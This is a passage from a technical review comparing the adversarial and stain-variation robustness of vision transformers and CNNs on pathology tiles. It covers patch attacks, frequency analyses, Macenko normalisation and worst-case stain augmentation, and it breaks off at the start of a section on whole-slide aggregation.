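The size of the loss gradient also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 90%. Doubling all its scores raises that probability to 99% and shrinks the loss gradient to about a quarter, but doesn't change any prediction or the perturbation needed to change it. A ViT that is merely more confident than a ResNet would therefore have smaller gradients without being harder to attack.

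A better measure divides the predicted class's lead by the steepness of that lead:

$$\varepsilon^{*} \approx \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sum_i \left|\partial (s_1 - s_2)/\partial x_i\right|}.$$

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the predicted class and the runner-up before the softmax. If the lead, s₁ − s₂, is 3 and the slopes add up to 2 per grey level, a perturbation of about 1.5 grey levels should change the prediction. Doubling the scores makes the network more confident, but it doubles both the lead and the slopes, so this estimate stays the same. Measuring ε* on a ViT and a ConvNeXt trained with the same recipe on the same slides would show whether the architecture or the training makes a network respond less steeply.

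### A grid in the noise

The perturbations computed on the ViT lined up with its patch borders, while those computed on the ResNet had no such regular structure. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that dividing the tile into patches leaves the ViT with less information about lines and edges, and so makes it less sensitive to fine-grained noise.

The grid has a simpler cause. A ViT multiplies every patch by the same matrix E to get its embedding. The gradient for the pixels of patch p is therefore

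$$\nabla_{x_p} L = E^{\top} g_p,$$

where g_p is the gradient at that patch's embedding. Two neighbouring pixels on either side of a border belong to different patches, with different values of g_p, so the noise can jump from one to the other. In a ResNet the first filters overlap, and neighbouring pixels share most of them. Any ViT should produce a grid, however fragile it is. The universal pattern that Wang and colleagues computed contained one as well, and it fooled the foundation models badly.

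*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that local detail matters. It ran four standard attacks on several kinds of transformer. Those that process local regions separately (Swin) or include convolutions (LeViT) were easier to attack than plain ViTs, but harder than CNNs of similar size. This fits the idea that extracting more local detail makes a network less robust, but it fits equally well with the idea that global attention makes it more robust. An experiment could separate the two explanations by replacing a ViT's patch embedding with overlapping convolutions and leaving its attention layers unchanged.

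### Better separated classes

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each tile's features to two numbers. They then plotted the 150 highest-scoring tiles to see how the features grouped. The classes looked more clearly separated in the ViT, and its clusters held together better under attack. The article also reports that the ViT's tiles lay closer to their own class centre and that its class centres lay further apart. The supplement gives the distances.

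The plots are weak evidence. They show only the two directions of greatest variation, which may reflect staining or the amount of blank background, while the classes separate along a third. The researchers also rescaled each component to run from 0 to 1, so a tile that moves the same distance in both plots may have moved by very different amounts in the original features.

The choice of tiles is a bigger problem. The highest-scoring tiles are those the network classifies with the most confidence, so they probably lie far from its decision boundary. A weak attack first changes the predictions for tiles near the boundary, and a plot of the 150 highest-scoring tiles mostly leaves those out.

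The distances are more informative than the plots. Rescaling the features would change the distances within and between classes by the same factor, so a difference in scale between the networks cannot make one network's classes both tighter and further apart. However, it is unclear from the methods section whether the team measured the distances in the full set of features or in the two rescaled components.

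Robustness also depends on how far the features move when the pixels change, so even a correct measurement of separation would not be enough. For example, two networks might both place the boundary halfway between their class centres. In the first, the centres are 10 units apart and one grey level of perturbation can move a tile by 20 units. In the second, the centres are 4 units apart and one grey level can move a tile by 2 units. The first network fails at a quarter of a grey level and the second at a full grey level, even though the second network's classes are closer together.

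The results without attacks also suggest that the difference is smaller than it looks in the plots. The two networks ranked kidney patients equally well. In the stomach task, the ViT's classes again looked better separated, but its AUROC was slightly lower than the ResNet's.

Finding that a model's features are stable under attack is nearly the same as finding that its predictions are. The last layer computes the class scores directly from the feature vector, so if that vector hardly changes, the scores can hardly change either. Stable features show that the perturbation lost its effect earlier in the network, but not where or why.

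Comparing the two models' clusters at budgets where PGD succeeds equally often could show whether stability adds anything to the success rate. PGD changed the same share of predictions on the ResNet at 0.06 grey levels as on the ViT at 0.38. If the ViT's clusters still held together better at these two budgets, its feature space would have a property that the success rate does not capture. If the clusters looked equally disturbed, the original difference in the plots would only reflect the greater damage to the ResNet.

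### Steady importance maps

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map of the regions that support a prediction. The method takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by how strongly the class score depends on it, and adds them up. Before an attack, the ResNet tended to rely on a single region of the tile and the ViT on several. As the attack grew stronger, the ResNet's heat map spread over larger and possibly irrelevant areas, while the ViT's did not visibly change.

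This comparison has the same weakness as the one between feature plots. A Grad-CAM map is computed for a particular class. If each map shows the predicted class, it switches to another class whenever an attack succeeds. At the largest of the small budgets, attacks succeeded on half of the ResNet's tiles and a seventh of the ViT's. Comparing only tiles on which the attacks on both models failed, or only those on which both succeeded, would remove this effect.

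Work on photographs shows that a network can fail while its attention maps stay nearly the same. Fu and colleagues show an example in which the attention maps of DeiT-S, a small ViT, barely changed under PGD at ε = 0.003 (0.77 grey levels). At a third of that budget, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S to 22%, so stable attention maps probably offer little protection.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) fooled a ResNet, a type of CNN, by altering one small square of a photograph. The map of the network's input gradients looked much the same afterwards.

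### Fine texture and coarse structure

A popular explanation outside pathology is that CNNs rely on fine texture and transformers on coarser structure. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) gives the example of a CNN that identifies a cat by its fur, whereas a ViT relies more on overall shape. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) repeats the usual conclusion that transformers are harder to attack because perturbations disrupt coarse features less.

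Researchers test this by treating an image as a sum of waves. Along one row of pixels, each wave has the form

$$a\cos(2\pi f x + \varphi),$$

where x is the position, a is the amplitude (the height of the wave), f is the frequency (how many times it repeats per pixel) and φ is the phase (where its crests lie). Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the difference between a pale and a dark half of a tile. High frequencies carry changes from one pixel to the next.

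Supporters of this explanation usually leave out a step. A budget of one grey level allows an attacker to use low frequencies as well as high ones. The attacker can add a fine checkerboard of +1 and −1, or add +1 to the whole left half of the tile and −1 to the right. Relying on low frequencies could still protect a network because low-frequency waves are much stronger than high-frequency ones in natural images. If the coarse signal has an amplitude of 40 grey levels and the fine signal an amplitude of 2, a perturbation of one grey level is 2.5% of the first and 50% of the second.

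Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, measured which image frequencies cause the errors. They attacked CNNs and transformers with perturbations of up to eight grey levels, then filtered the attacked and original images to keep only frequencies below a cut-off. With a low cut-off, the CNNs were equally accurate on both sets. As the cut-off rose, accuracy on the attacked images first increased to about 40%, because the networks had more detail to work with, and then fell to zero.

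When only low frequencies remained, the transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean images. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies in CNNs and through low and middle frequencies in transformers. Adversarially trained CNNs also showed a gap at low and middle frequencies, so they resemble transformers in this respect even though they resist attack for a different reason.

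This is good evidence that the two architectures depend on different frequencies, but weaker evidence that the difference makes transformers robust, because both kinds of network ended at zero accuracy without adversarial training. The CIFAR photographs are also only 32 pixels wide, so even their finest detail is coarse compared with that of a tissue tile.

A preference for low frequencies can also be a weakness. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) attacked images by altering chosen frequencies, or the amplitude or phase of the images' frequency components. They found that transformers rely more than CNNs on phase and low frequencies, which can make them more vulnerable to such attacks. Phase determines where edges and shapes appear, so changing it would plausibly impair a network that recognises shapes.

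Transformers can also learn from local detail when they have to. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) describes a ViT trained on photographs with shuffled or individually rotated patches. These changes destroy the overall shape but keep the content of each patch. The ViT still learned useful features, but the training made it less robust. The features a ViT relies on therefore depend on its training task as well as its architecture.

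Diagnosis from tissue may depend on small details. At half a micrometre per pixel, the finest pattern a tile can capture repeats every micrometre. A nucleus is roughly 10 to 20 pixels wide. Nucleoli, the small bodies inside nuclei that pathologists use to grade kidney tumours, span only a few pixels. A ViT needs such fine detail to grade tumours well, but it might lose its protection against adversarial attacks if it learns to use that detail.

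Both tasks in the 2022 study depend more on coarse structure. Intestinal stomach cancer forms glands while diffuse stomach cancer grows as scattered cells, and papillary kidney cancer forms finger-like folds. If the frequency explanation is right, these tasks favour the ViT, and its advantage should shrink when the same networks learn to grade nuclei on the same slides.

None of these frequency experiments used tissue. The closest result is from AdvDrop, which removes fine detail. It changed somewhat fewer predictions on the ViT than on the ResNet, which fits the explanation, but it still changed 45% to 62% of the ViT's predictions, far more than one would expect if the ViT hardly used fine detail. AdvDrop also behaved oddly at its higher strengths, so these numbers are weak evidence.

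A direct test of this explanation would be to run PGD on tissue tiles and keep only one frequency band of the perturbation after each step, with the same limit in grey levels for every band. If the explanation is right, the ViT should be much more robust than a matched CNN to high-frequency perturbations, but equally or less robust to low-frequency ones.

### Attacks on a single patch

Every attack in the 2022 study either limited how much each pixel could change or removed detail from the whole tile. But two studies of photographs allowed attackers to change a few patches by any amount, and found transformers easier to fool than CNNs.

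Gu and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison by training ResNet-50 with exactly the same recipe as DeiT-S, including its augmentation. The two networks reached similar accuracy. The attack replaced one to four of each photograph's 196 patches with noise and adjusted that noise over 10,000 steps. For comparison, they also applied 15 ordinary kinds of damage, such as blur, to randomly chosen patches. The table gives the attack success rate, or the error rate for ordinary damage, as a percentage of the images that both networks had classified correctly.

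| Change to the photograph | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patch, adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 2 patches, adversarial | 59.3 | 95.4 |
| 4 patches, adversarial | 87.2 | 100 |
| 96 patches, ordinary damage | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| All 196 patches, ordinary damage | 49.8 | 38.9 |

The same transformer tolerated ordinary damage better than the convolutional network did, but adversarial patches worse. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to self-attention, which can give a damaged patch little weight but can also be steered towards a patch the attacker chooses. Suppose all 197 vectors in a layer have an attention score of 0, so each gets about 0.5% of the weight. If the attacker raises one patch's score to 8, the softmax gives that patch 94% of the weight, and the attention output then comes almost entirely from it.

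Their measurements only partly support this. The attacked patch accounted for 2.0% of the total input gradient in DeiT-S and 0.4% in the ResNet. The DeiT-S figure is about four times the patch's share of the image area, but the patch was still far from controlling the model completely.

Changing the attention gives stronger evidence. Gu and colleagues divided all attention scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax, which evens out the weights. In the example above, dividing by 2 would cut the attacked patch's weight from 94% to 22%. The change made the transformers harder to fool and hardly affected their accuracy on unaltered images. They also tested Mixer, a network that divides images into patches but has no attention. The attack fooled Mixer on 31.4% of images, about as often as it fooled the ResNet, so dividing an image into patches is not enough to cause the weakness.

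The attack depends on the patch grid, however. When Gu and colleagues moved a finished adversarial patch by a single pixel, its success rate on DeiT-S fell to 0.3%. Moving it by 16 pixels, so that it lined up with the next input patch, gave 8.4%. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) treats this need for alignment as the main limitation of earlier attacks. But an attacker who knows the position in advance doesn't need alignment. When Gu and colleagues computed the noise for a randomly placed square, it still fooled DeiT-S on 47.9% of images.

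Fu and colleagues designed their attack, Patch-Fool, for transformers. It finds the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, then alters it to raise the classification loss and draw still more attention. They compared DeiT and ResNet models of similar size but used the published versions, which differ in training recipe. With changes limited to a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-S kept 18.7 percentage points more accuracy under PGD than ResNet-50 did. The next table gives accuracy as a percentage of 2,500 photographs and shows how the models' ranking changed with the form of the attack.

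| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of the image, anywhere | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4% of the image, within one patch | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| One whole patch, by up to 8 grey levels | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| One whole patch, by up to 128 grey levels | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| One whole patch, without limit | 6.3 | 24.0 |

The first two rows allow the same number of changed pixels, enough to fill about four-fifths of a patch. DeiT-S did better than the convolutional network when these pixels were spread over the photograph and worse when they were all in one patch. Within one patch, it did better against mild changes and worse against strong ones. Which of the two networks is more robust therefore depends on how the changes are distributed and how strong they are.

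The two studies disagree about which architecture better resists mild changes. When changes to one patch were limited to eight grey levels, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny, a still smaller ViT, on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on only 2.9%. Fu and colleagues found DeiT-tiny more robust, with 57.6% accuracy under attack compared with 45.3% for ResNet-18. Training is a likely reason, since only Gu and colleagues trained the ResNet with the transformer's recipe. The studies also chose the patches differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

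Gu and colleagues also found a reason to doubt the BiT control in the 2022 study. Unlike a standard ResNet, BiT uses group normalisation and weight standardisation, which rescales the filters. In small networks trained on CIFAR photographs, a one-patch attack succeeded 51.3% of the time with weight standardisation alone and 71.1% when group normalisation was added. These components may therefore account for part of BiT's vulnerability and could have hidden a benefit from its larger pretraining dataset.

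Recent papers mostly repeat these findings. Ou and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers still disagree about whether ViTs are consistently more robust, and cited Patch-Fool as the main counterexample. *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* likewise describes ViTs as more sensitive to localised attacks.

Neither patch study used tissue images. At 0.5 µm per pixel, a 16-pixel patch is 8 µm wide, about the size of a nucleus. Gu and colleagues found that the attack worked about equally well anywhere in the image on DeiT, but best near the centre on a ResNet. If this holds for tissue, an attacker could target DeiT by changing a patch of empty background, without altering any cells.

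The two studies suggest that global attention may make ViTs more robust to small changes spread over the whole image but more vulnerable to attacks on a single patch. Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, was easier to attack than plain ViTs when Fu and colleagues changed the whole image slightly. It was as robust as the CNNs when Gu and colleagues attacked single patches. One way to test this explanation would be to train a ViT, a Swin, a Mixer and a ConvNeXt with the same recipe on the same slides, then attack each in both ways. If global attention is responsible, the ViT should do best against small changes to the whole tile and worst against a single altered patch. If the Mixer matched the ViT against small changes, the protection would have to come from something else they share, such as the division into patches.

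## Accounting for stain variation and stain normalisation

Two laboratories that stain the same tissue produce slides of different colours, and a network has to cope with this difference even without an attack. Many systems first recolour each tile to match a common reference, as Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues did. Recolouring also changes any adversarial perturbation already in the tile, so a robustness result depends on whether the perturbation was added before or after recolouring.

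### Where the colour differences come from

The colour of a slide depends on the dye's concentration, manufacturer and temperature, and on how long the dye stays on the tissue, as *StainCUT* explains. *Computational pathology for musculoskeletal conditions using machine learning* adds the acidity of the reagents, the number of washes and the slide's time on the shelf, which matters because many stains oxidise. Scanners also differ in how they record colour.

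*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of staining and scanning separately using PLISM, a public collection of neighbouring sections from 46 human tissue types, stained with 13 protocols and imaged on seven slide scanners. Haematoxylin strength varied more between protocols than between scanners. The colour difference between haematoxylin and eosin, measured as an angle, varied more between scanners (a typical spread of 3.7 degrees) than between protocols (1.9 degrees). Replacing a scanner can therefore change the colours of a hospital's images even if its staining stays the same.

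Even a new staining batch can cause errors. *Predicting Response to Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Melanoma*, a review, describes a lung cancer model that failed to generalise to slides that were from the same tissue block but stained at a different time.

### Optical density

A layer of dye absorbs a fixed fraction of the light that reaches it, so two layers multiply their effects. Taking the logarithm turns the multiplication into addition. The optical density of a pixel is the negative logarithm of the share of light that gets through, and it equals the stain colours times the stain amounts:

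$$-\ln\frac{I}{I_0} = a_H s_H + a_E s_E.$$

Here I is the vector of the pixel's red, green and blue values, and I₀ is the brightness of empty glass, usually 255. The vector s_H describes how strongly haematoxylin absorbs red, green and blue light, and a_H is the amount of haematoxylin at that pixel. The vector s_E and the amount a_E are the same quantities for eosin.

A pixel in a nucleus might have a haematoxylin amount of 1 and an eosin amount of 0.2. Typical stain colours are (0.56, 0.72, 0.41) for haematoxylin and (0.22, 0.80, 0.56) for eosin. The red density is then 0.56 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.2 = 0.604, and the red value is 255 × e^(−0.604), or 139. In the next table, only the haematoxylin amount changes.

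| Haematoxylin amount | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 167 | 133 | 173 |
| 1.00 | 139 | 106 | 151 |
| 1.10 | 132 | 98 | 145 |
| 3.22 | 40 | 21 | 61 |

With 10% more haematoxylin, the pixel darkens by six to eight grey levels. That is 16 to 20 times the highest of the three small budgets in the 2022 study (0.38 of a grey level) and more than the budget of four grey levels common in work on photographs. The amounts 0.68 and 3.22 are the lowest and highest among the reference conditions that Schoenpflug and colleagues chose from PLISM, after excluding overnight haematoxylin staining as unrealistic. Going from the lower amount to the higher changes every channel of this pixel by more than 100 grey levels. Their colorectal cancer slides from another collection covered nearly the same range, from 0.57 to 3.10.

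A change in staining is much larger than an adversarial perturbation but can vary in far fewer ways. If the staining is even, a few numbers for the amounts and colours of the two stains describe the change across the whole tile. An attacker can choose each of the 786,432 values in a 512 × 512 RGB tile separately and make every change shift the model's score in the same direction, whereas the effects of an even darkening partly cancel.

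Networks can also learn to ignore ordinary colour changes. One standard method, described in *Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images*, randomly shifts each colour channel of the training tiles by up to 13 grey levels and changes its contrast by up to 10%. A network trained this way may tolerate a 13-level shift across the whole tile but still fail under an adversarial perturbation of one grey level.

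### Macenko normalisation

Marc Macenko and colleagues published their normalisation method in 2009. It estimates how much of each dye a pixel holds, then redraws the pixel with the dyes of a reference image:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density and set aside those with almost no dye.
2. Find the plane that best fits the remaining pixels, using singular value decomposition. With only two dyes, every density should lie close to the plane that contains their two colours.
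3. Measure each pixel's direction within this plane. Pixels near one extreme hold almost only haematoxylin, and pixels near the other almost only eosin. Their directions, usually taken at the 1st and 99th percentiles, serve as the stain colours.
4. Solve the density equation at each pixel for the two stain amounts.
5. Scale the amounts so that a high percentile, usually the 99th, matches that of the reference image.
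6. Multiply the scaled amounts by the reference's stain colours and convert the result back to grey levels.

The method needs enough of both dyes to find the two extremes, so it can give wrong results on a tile that contains mostly one dye. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* warns that normalisation can also fail when a slide looks very different from the reference.

Evidence that normalisation makes networks more accurate is mixed. *Stain Consistency Learning* (2023) compared ten methods for outlining structures in stained tissue and found that traditional normalisation helped little, while varying the stain during training helped significantly. *SemaNorm* (2026) describes foundation models as relatively robust to stain variation and presents normalisation as important mainly for the many systems that don't use these models.

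### Noise before or after the normaliser

Let N be the normaliser, x the image and δ the perturbation. If the perturbation is added after normalisation, the network receives N(x) + δ, and the budget directly limits the perturbation that reaches it. If the perturbation is added before normalisation, the network receives N(x + δ), and the normaliser may have changed the perturbation's size and colour.

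The effect is easiest to see with a single dye. Suppose the slide is half as strongly stained as the reference, so the normaliser doubles every density. A pale pixel with a value of 200 becomes 157, and one with 204 becomes 163. A perturbation of four grey levels has grown to about six. A darker pixel with a value of 100 becomes 39, and one with 104 becomes 42, so the same perturbation has shrunk to about three. In general, if the normaliser multiplies the density by s, it multiplies a small perturbation by

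$$s\left(\frac{I}{255}\right)^{s-1}.$$

If the slide already matches the reference, s is 1 and the perturbation keeps its size.

A normaliser that models two dyes also removes part of the perturbation. It can represent only colours that a mixture of haematoxylin and eosin could produce, so it discards any component outside the plane of those two stains. If the output is then rounded to whole grey levels, the rounding removes most of what is left of a very small perturbation.

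An attacker may also be able to target the normaliser. It estimates the stain colours from the most extreme pixels, so changing those pixels could shift the colours of the whole tile. It is an open question whether this works when each pixel can change by only a few grey levels.

A fair test has to compute the attack through the normaliser. If a researcher computes noise on the normalised tile but adds it to the original tile before normalisation, the attack may fail only because the normaliser altered noise designed for a different image. The attacker should instead follow the gradient of f(N(x)), the network's score after normalisation, with respect to the original pixels. Differentiating the percentile estimates is awkward, but the attacker can hold the stain colours fixed during each gradient calculation and estimate them again before the next step. An attack should count as successful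 only if the network still misclassifies the tile after the complete normaliser is applied.

An attacker who alters a scanned file acts before stain normalisation, while one who can change the running software may act after it. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues probably added their noise after normalisation, since they list Macenko normalisation among the steps that prepare the tiles and describe the attacks separately, but they do not state the order. Foote and colleagues do not mention normalisation. Wang and colleagues added their universal pattern to tiles from public collections and passed the result straight to the encoder. The pattern they computed on colon tiles also worked on tumour tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, so the colour differences between the two collections did not neutralise it.

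These experiments allow comparisons between networks that receive the same normalised tiles, but they don't measure what a normaliser does to adversarial noise. A budget applied after normalisation also cannot be read as a limit on changes to the scanned file, because the conversion differs from pixel to pixel.

### Ordinary stain changes and worst-case ones

Schoenpflug and colleagues tested how much realistic changes in staining affect a diagnosis. They trained 300 classifiers to detect microsatellite instability, a DNA repair defect that doctors consider when choosing treatment for colorectal cancer. A third used features from UNI2-h, a third from H-optimus-1 and a third from Virchow2. The team added six public models and tested all 306 on slides from 738 patients, in the original colours and in four simulated conditions. Two conditions weakened or strengthened the stains, and two made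 the dye colours more or less alike.

On the original slides, the AUROCs ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. Each model's AUROC differed by 0.007 to 0.079 between its best and worst conditions. More accurate models tended to vary slightly less, but the correlation was weak (−0.22 in the article's abstract and −0.28 in its results).

A PGD perturbation of 0.38 of a grey level lowered the kidney AUROC of even the ViT in the 2022 study by 0.131, more than any of the 306 models lost across the simulated stains. The tasks and encoders differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with the idea that the direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size.

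The four conditions are only a sample, and some other combination of stain colour and amount may do more harm to a given model. A worst-case test would search for that combination with gradients, as PGD does for pixels. The search should change the stain amounts by the same factor across the tile, because changing them separately at each pixel could darken or erase individual nuclei and so alter the diagnosis. *Stain Consistency Learning* draws a related distinction by training networks to ignore stain colour but remain sensitive to stain amount, which reflects real differences in structure.

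Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, uses such a search to produce training images. At each training step, five steps of PGD look for the stain change that raises the loss L most:

$$\max_{\delta_W,\,\delta_h} L\Big(f\big(I_0\,e^{-(W+\delta_W)(h\odot(1+\delta_h))}\big),\,y\Big).$$

W holds the two stain colours, h holds the stain amounts, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The search can rotate the colours by δ_W and rescale the amounts by δ_h. The network f then trains on the restained tile with the correct label y. This resembles adversarial training on pixel noise, except that the perturbations can change only the tile's staining.

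Hong tested the method on lymph-node tiles from five hospitals, training a DenseNet-121 to detect tumour on tiles from three of them and using tiles from a new hospital for the final test. The table gives the model's accuracy in that test over five training runs.

| Treatment of colour during training | Accuracy at the new hospital (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 ± 11.3 |
| Macenko normalisation | 78.0 ± 14.7 |
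| Random stain changes, weak | 80.4 ± 6.6 |
| Random stain changes, strong | 88.4 ± 7.3 |
| Worst-case changes to general image properties such as hue, contrast and sharpness (AdvST) | 56.4 ± 7.1 |
| Worst-case stain changes | 93.9 ± 1.6 |

Worst-case stain changes gave the highest accuracy and the most consistent runs. If the ± values are standard deviations, their 5.5-point lead over strong random changes could easily have arisen by chance, given five runs of each. Their lead over weak random changes is clearer.

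Hong sets the search limits from 1,000 training images and claims that each stain parameter of a new hospital will fall within them with at least 95% confidence. The statistical bound behind this claim assumes that the new images come from the same distribution as the training images. Images from a new hospital may well come from a different distribution, and images from three hospitals give little information about how much hospitals differ.

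The limits are also very wide. Stain colours can rotate by up to 20.2 degrees and stain amounts can change by up to 98.7%, so a dye can almost vanish or nearly double. In the colorectal slides that Schoenpflug and colleagues measured, the colours of the two dyes were only 5.1 to 23.6 degrees apart, so a rotation of 20 degrees could make eosin look like haematoxylin. The method may work more by teaching the network to rely very little on colour than by covering realistic stains.

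Hong does not report how much the search lowers a trained network's accuracy or test a transformer. The experiment supports worst-case staining as a training method for one CNN, but doesn't show whether a CNN or a transformer would better withstand it as an attack.

### CNNs and transformers on another laboratory's slides

*From Modern CNNs to Vision Transformers* (Springenberg, Frommholz and colleagues, 2022) provides a fairly direct comparison under ordinary stain changes. The team fine-tuned eleven networks with the same recipe, starting from public weights pretrained on photographs. The networks learned to recognise breast cancer from one of two collections, IDC or BreaKHis. The team then tested each network on new tiles from its own collection, on the same tiles recoloured to resemble the other collection, and on real tiles from the other collection.

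To recolour the tiles, they trained a CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate between two sets of images without matched pairs. It can change colours differently in different parts of a tile. This matters because shifting the hue of an entire tile hardly affected the classifiers, which had all trained with random shifts across the whole range of hues.

The next table shows their published AUROCs averaged over five CNNs (two BiT ResNets, Inception-v3 and two ConvNeXts) and four transformers (two ViTs and two Swins). It leaves out two networks that combine convolutions with self-attention.

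| Training collection and test tiles | CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, original tiles | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| IDC, recoloured tiles | 0.915 | 0.922 |
| IDC, tiles from BreaKHis | 0.653 | 0.608 |
| BreaKHis, original tiles | 0.966 | 0.969 |
| BreaKHis, recoloured tiles | 0.855 | 0.835 |
| BreaKHis, tiles from IDC | 0.662 | 0.626 |

The transformers did slightly better than the CNNs in one recolouring test and slightly worse in the other. On real tiles from the other collection, they trailed by about four points in both directions, but much of that gap comes from Inception-v3, the best pure CNN in both tests. Without it, the CNNs would average about 0.64 in each. Springenberg and colleagues conclude that no architecture stands out as particularly robust. The transformers showed no advantage here comparable to the ViT's large advantage against adversarial noise in the 2022 study.

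Colour explains only part of the loss in performance between collections. Recolouring lowered the average AUROCs by 0.02 to 0.13, while moving to the other collection lowered them by about 0.3. The two collections also differ in resolution, preparation and choice of cases, although the team tried to match them. Some of the loss from recolouring may come from the CycleGAN rather than the new stain, because the CycleGAN may add faint artefacts or change colours that carry diagnostic information.

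### Hospital signatures in the features

Foundation models were trained on far more slides than the networks in that comparison, yet their features still reveal where a slide came from. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that the models' outputs can change when a different scanner digitises the same tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models and found that the hospital's influence on their features varied widely between models.

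It introduced a measure called the robustness index, which compares each tile with the tiles whose features are most similar. The index counts neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital (SO) and neighbours with a different class from the same hospital (OS):

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\mathrm{SO}}{\mathrm{SO}+\mathrm{OS}}.$$

With 60 neighbours of the first kind and 40 of the second, the index is 0.6. An index below 0.5 means that a shared hospital counts for more than a shared diagnosis. PathoROB, the benchmark built on this index, covers 28 classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

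*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) measured the signature more directly by training one small classifier to predict the hospital from a tile's features and another to predict the disease. The study used 4,029 breast cancer tiles from four hospitals and compared ten pathology models with a ResNet-50. The table gives AUROCs for some of these models, and a lower hospital AUROC means a weaker signature.

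| Encoder | Hospital | Disease | Hospital, after adaptor | Disease, after adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| TITAN | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Virchow | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| UNI | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Of the eleven encoders, only TITAN produced features that revealed the hospital less clearly than the ResNet-50's. This is not good evidence that convolutions reduce hospital signatures, because the encoders also differ in size and pretraining. The ResNet-50 also had the lowest AUROC for disease, so its features may carry less information about the tissue in general.

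The adaptor in the last two columns is a small network that transforms the features before classification. Zhang trained it to help the disease classifier and mislead the hospital classifier. Papers call this "adversarial" training, and *H&E-adversarial network* (2022) applies the same idea to stain colour. The adversary is a second classifier that detects traces of the hospital or stain, and neither method computes a perturbation of the image.

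The adaptor removed most of the hospital signal with little loss of diagnostic performance. But the training and test tiles came from the same four hospitals, so the experiment doesn't show that the adaptor helps at a new hospital. A classifier also might not use the hospital signal even when the features contain it.

### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

Foote and colleagues recommend adversarial attacks partly as a way to test robustness to natural variation, since no test set can include every scanner and staining protocol. This assumes that a network robust to adversarial noise will also perform well on a new laboratory's slides, or at least that a network that fails one test is likely to fail the other.

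A few studies have measured both kinds of robustness on the same models. *MorphGen* (2025) trains a classifier on slides from one source and uses tissue structure to help it generalise to others. Under PGD at three strengths, it remained more accurate than all the methods it was compared with. The second most accurate method also trained its features to stay similar across versions of an image. This suggests such training can help with both problems, although accuracy under attack also depends on how accurate each model was before the attack.

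*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tested seven foundation models before and after extra training on PLISM. The training pulls together the features of the same spot of tissue under different stains and scanners, and pushes apart those of different spots. The robustness index rose for all seven models, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. The paper also tested the models on *THUNDER*, the benchmark that includes adversarial attacks. Overall rank across the benchmark's six tasks improved for six models, and UNI2-h stayed first. This rank combines resistance to attack with tasks such as segmentation, so a better rank does not necessarily mean better resistance.

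An encoder that is more robust to adversarial attacks may be less robust to stain variation. H-optimus-1 lost far more performance than Virchow2 under the attacks in *THUNDER*, but classifiers built on H-optimus-1 were more stable than those built on Virchow2 in the stain simulations of Schoenpflug and colleagues. This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies used different tasks and earlier work had found Virchow2 more robust to differences between hospitals.

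No published study appears to have measured the effects of both stain shift and adversarial noise on a matched CNN and transformer. Springenberg and colleagues have released their training and evaluation code, so a researcher could retrain their networks and attack each with PGD at one, two and four grey levels. Comparing the resulting drops in performance with those on recoloured tiles would show whether the networks most robust to a new stain are also the most robust to an attack.

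## Carrying the test from tiles to whole-slide predictions

Most of the attacks described so far were evaluated on single tiles, but a hospital acts on the prediction for the whole slide. The aggregator determines how much one altered tile can change that prediction. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues averaged the tile scores. Attention pooling, a form of multiple instance learning, has since become the standard choice for sorting tumours into subtypes, according to *ASMIL* (2026). An attacker faces very different problems under tile-level training and multiple instance learning, even though the two performed similarly on a range of tasks in a benchmark cited by the review *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* (2024).

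### How much one tile counts

Let a slide have N tiles, and let s_i be the score of tile i, between 0 and 1. Averaging and taking the maximum give the slide scores

$$S_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,\qquad S_{\max}=\max_i s_i.$$

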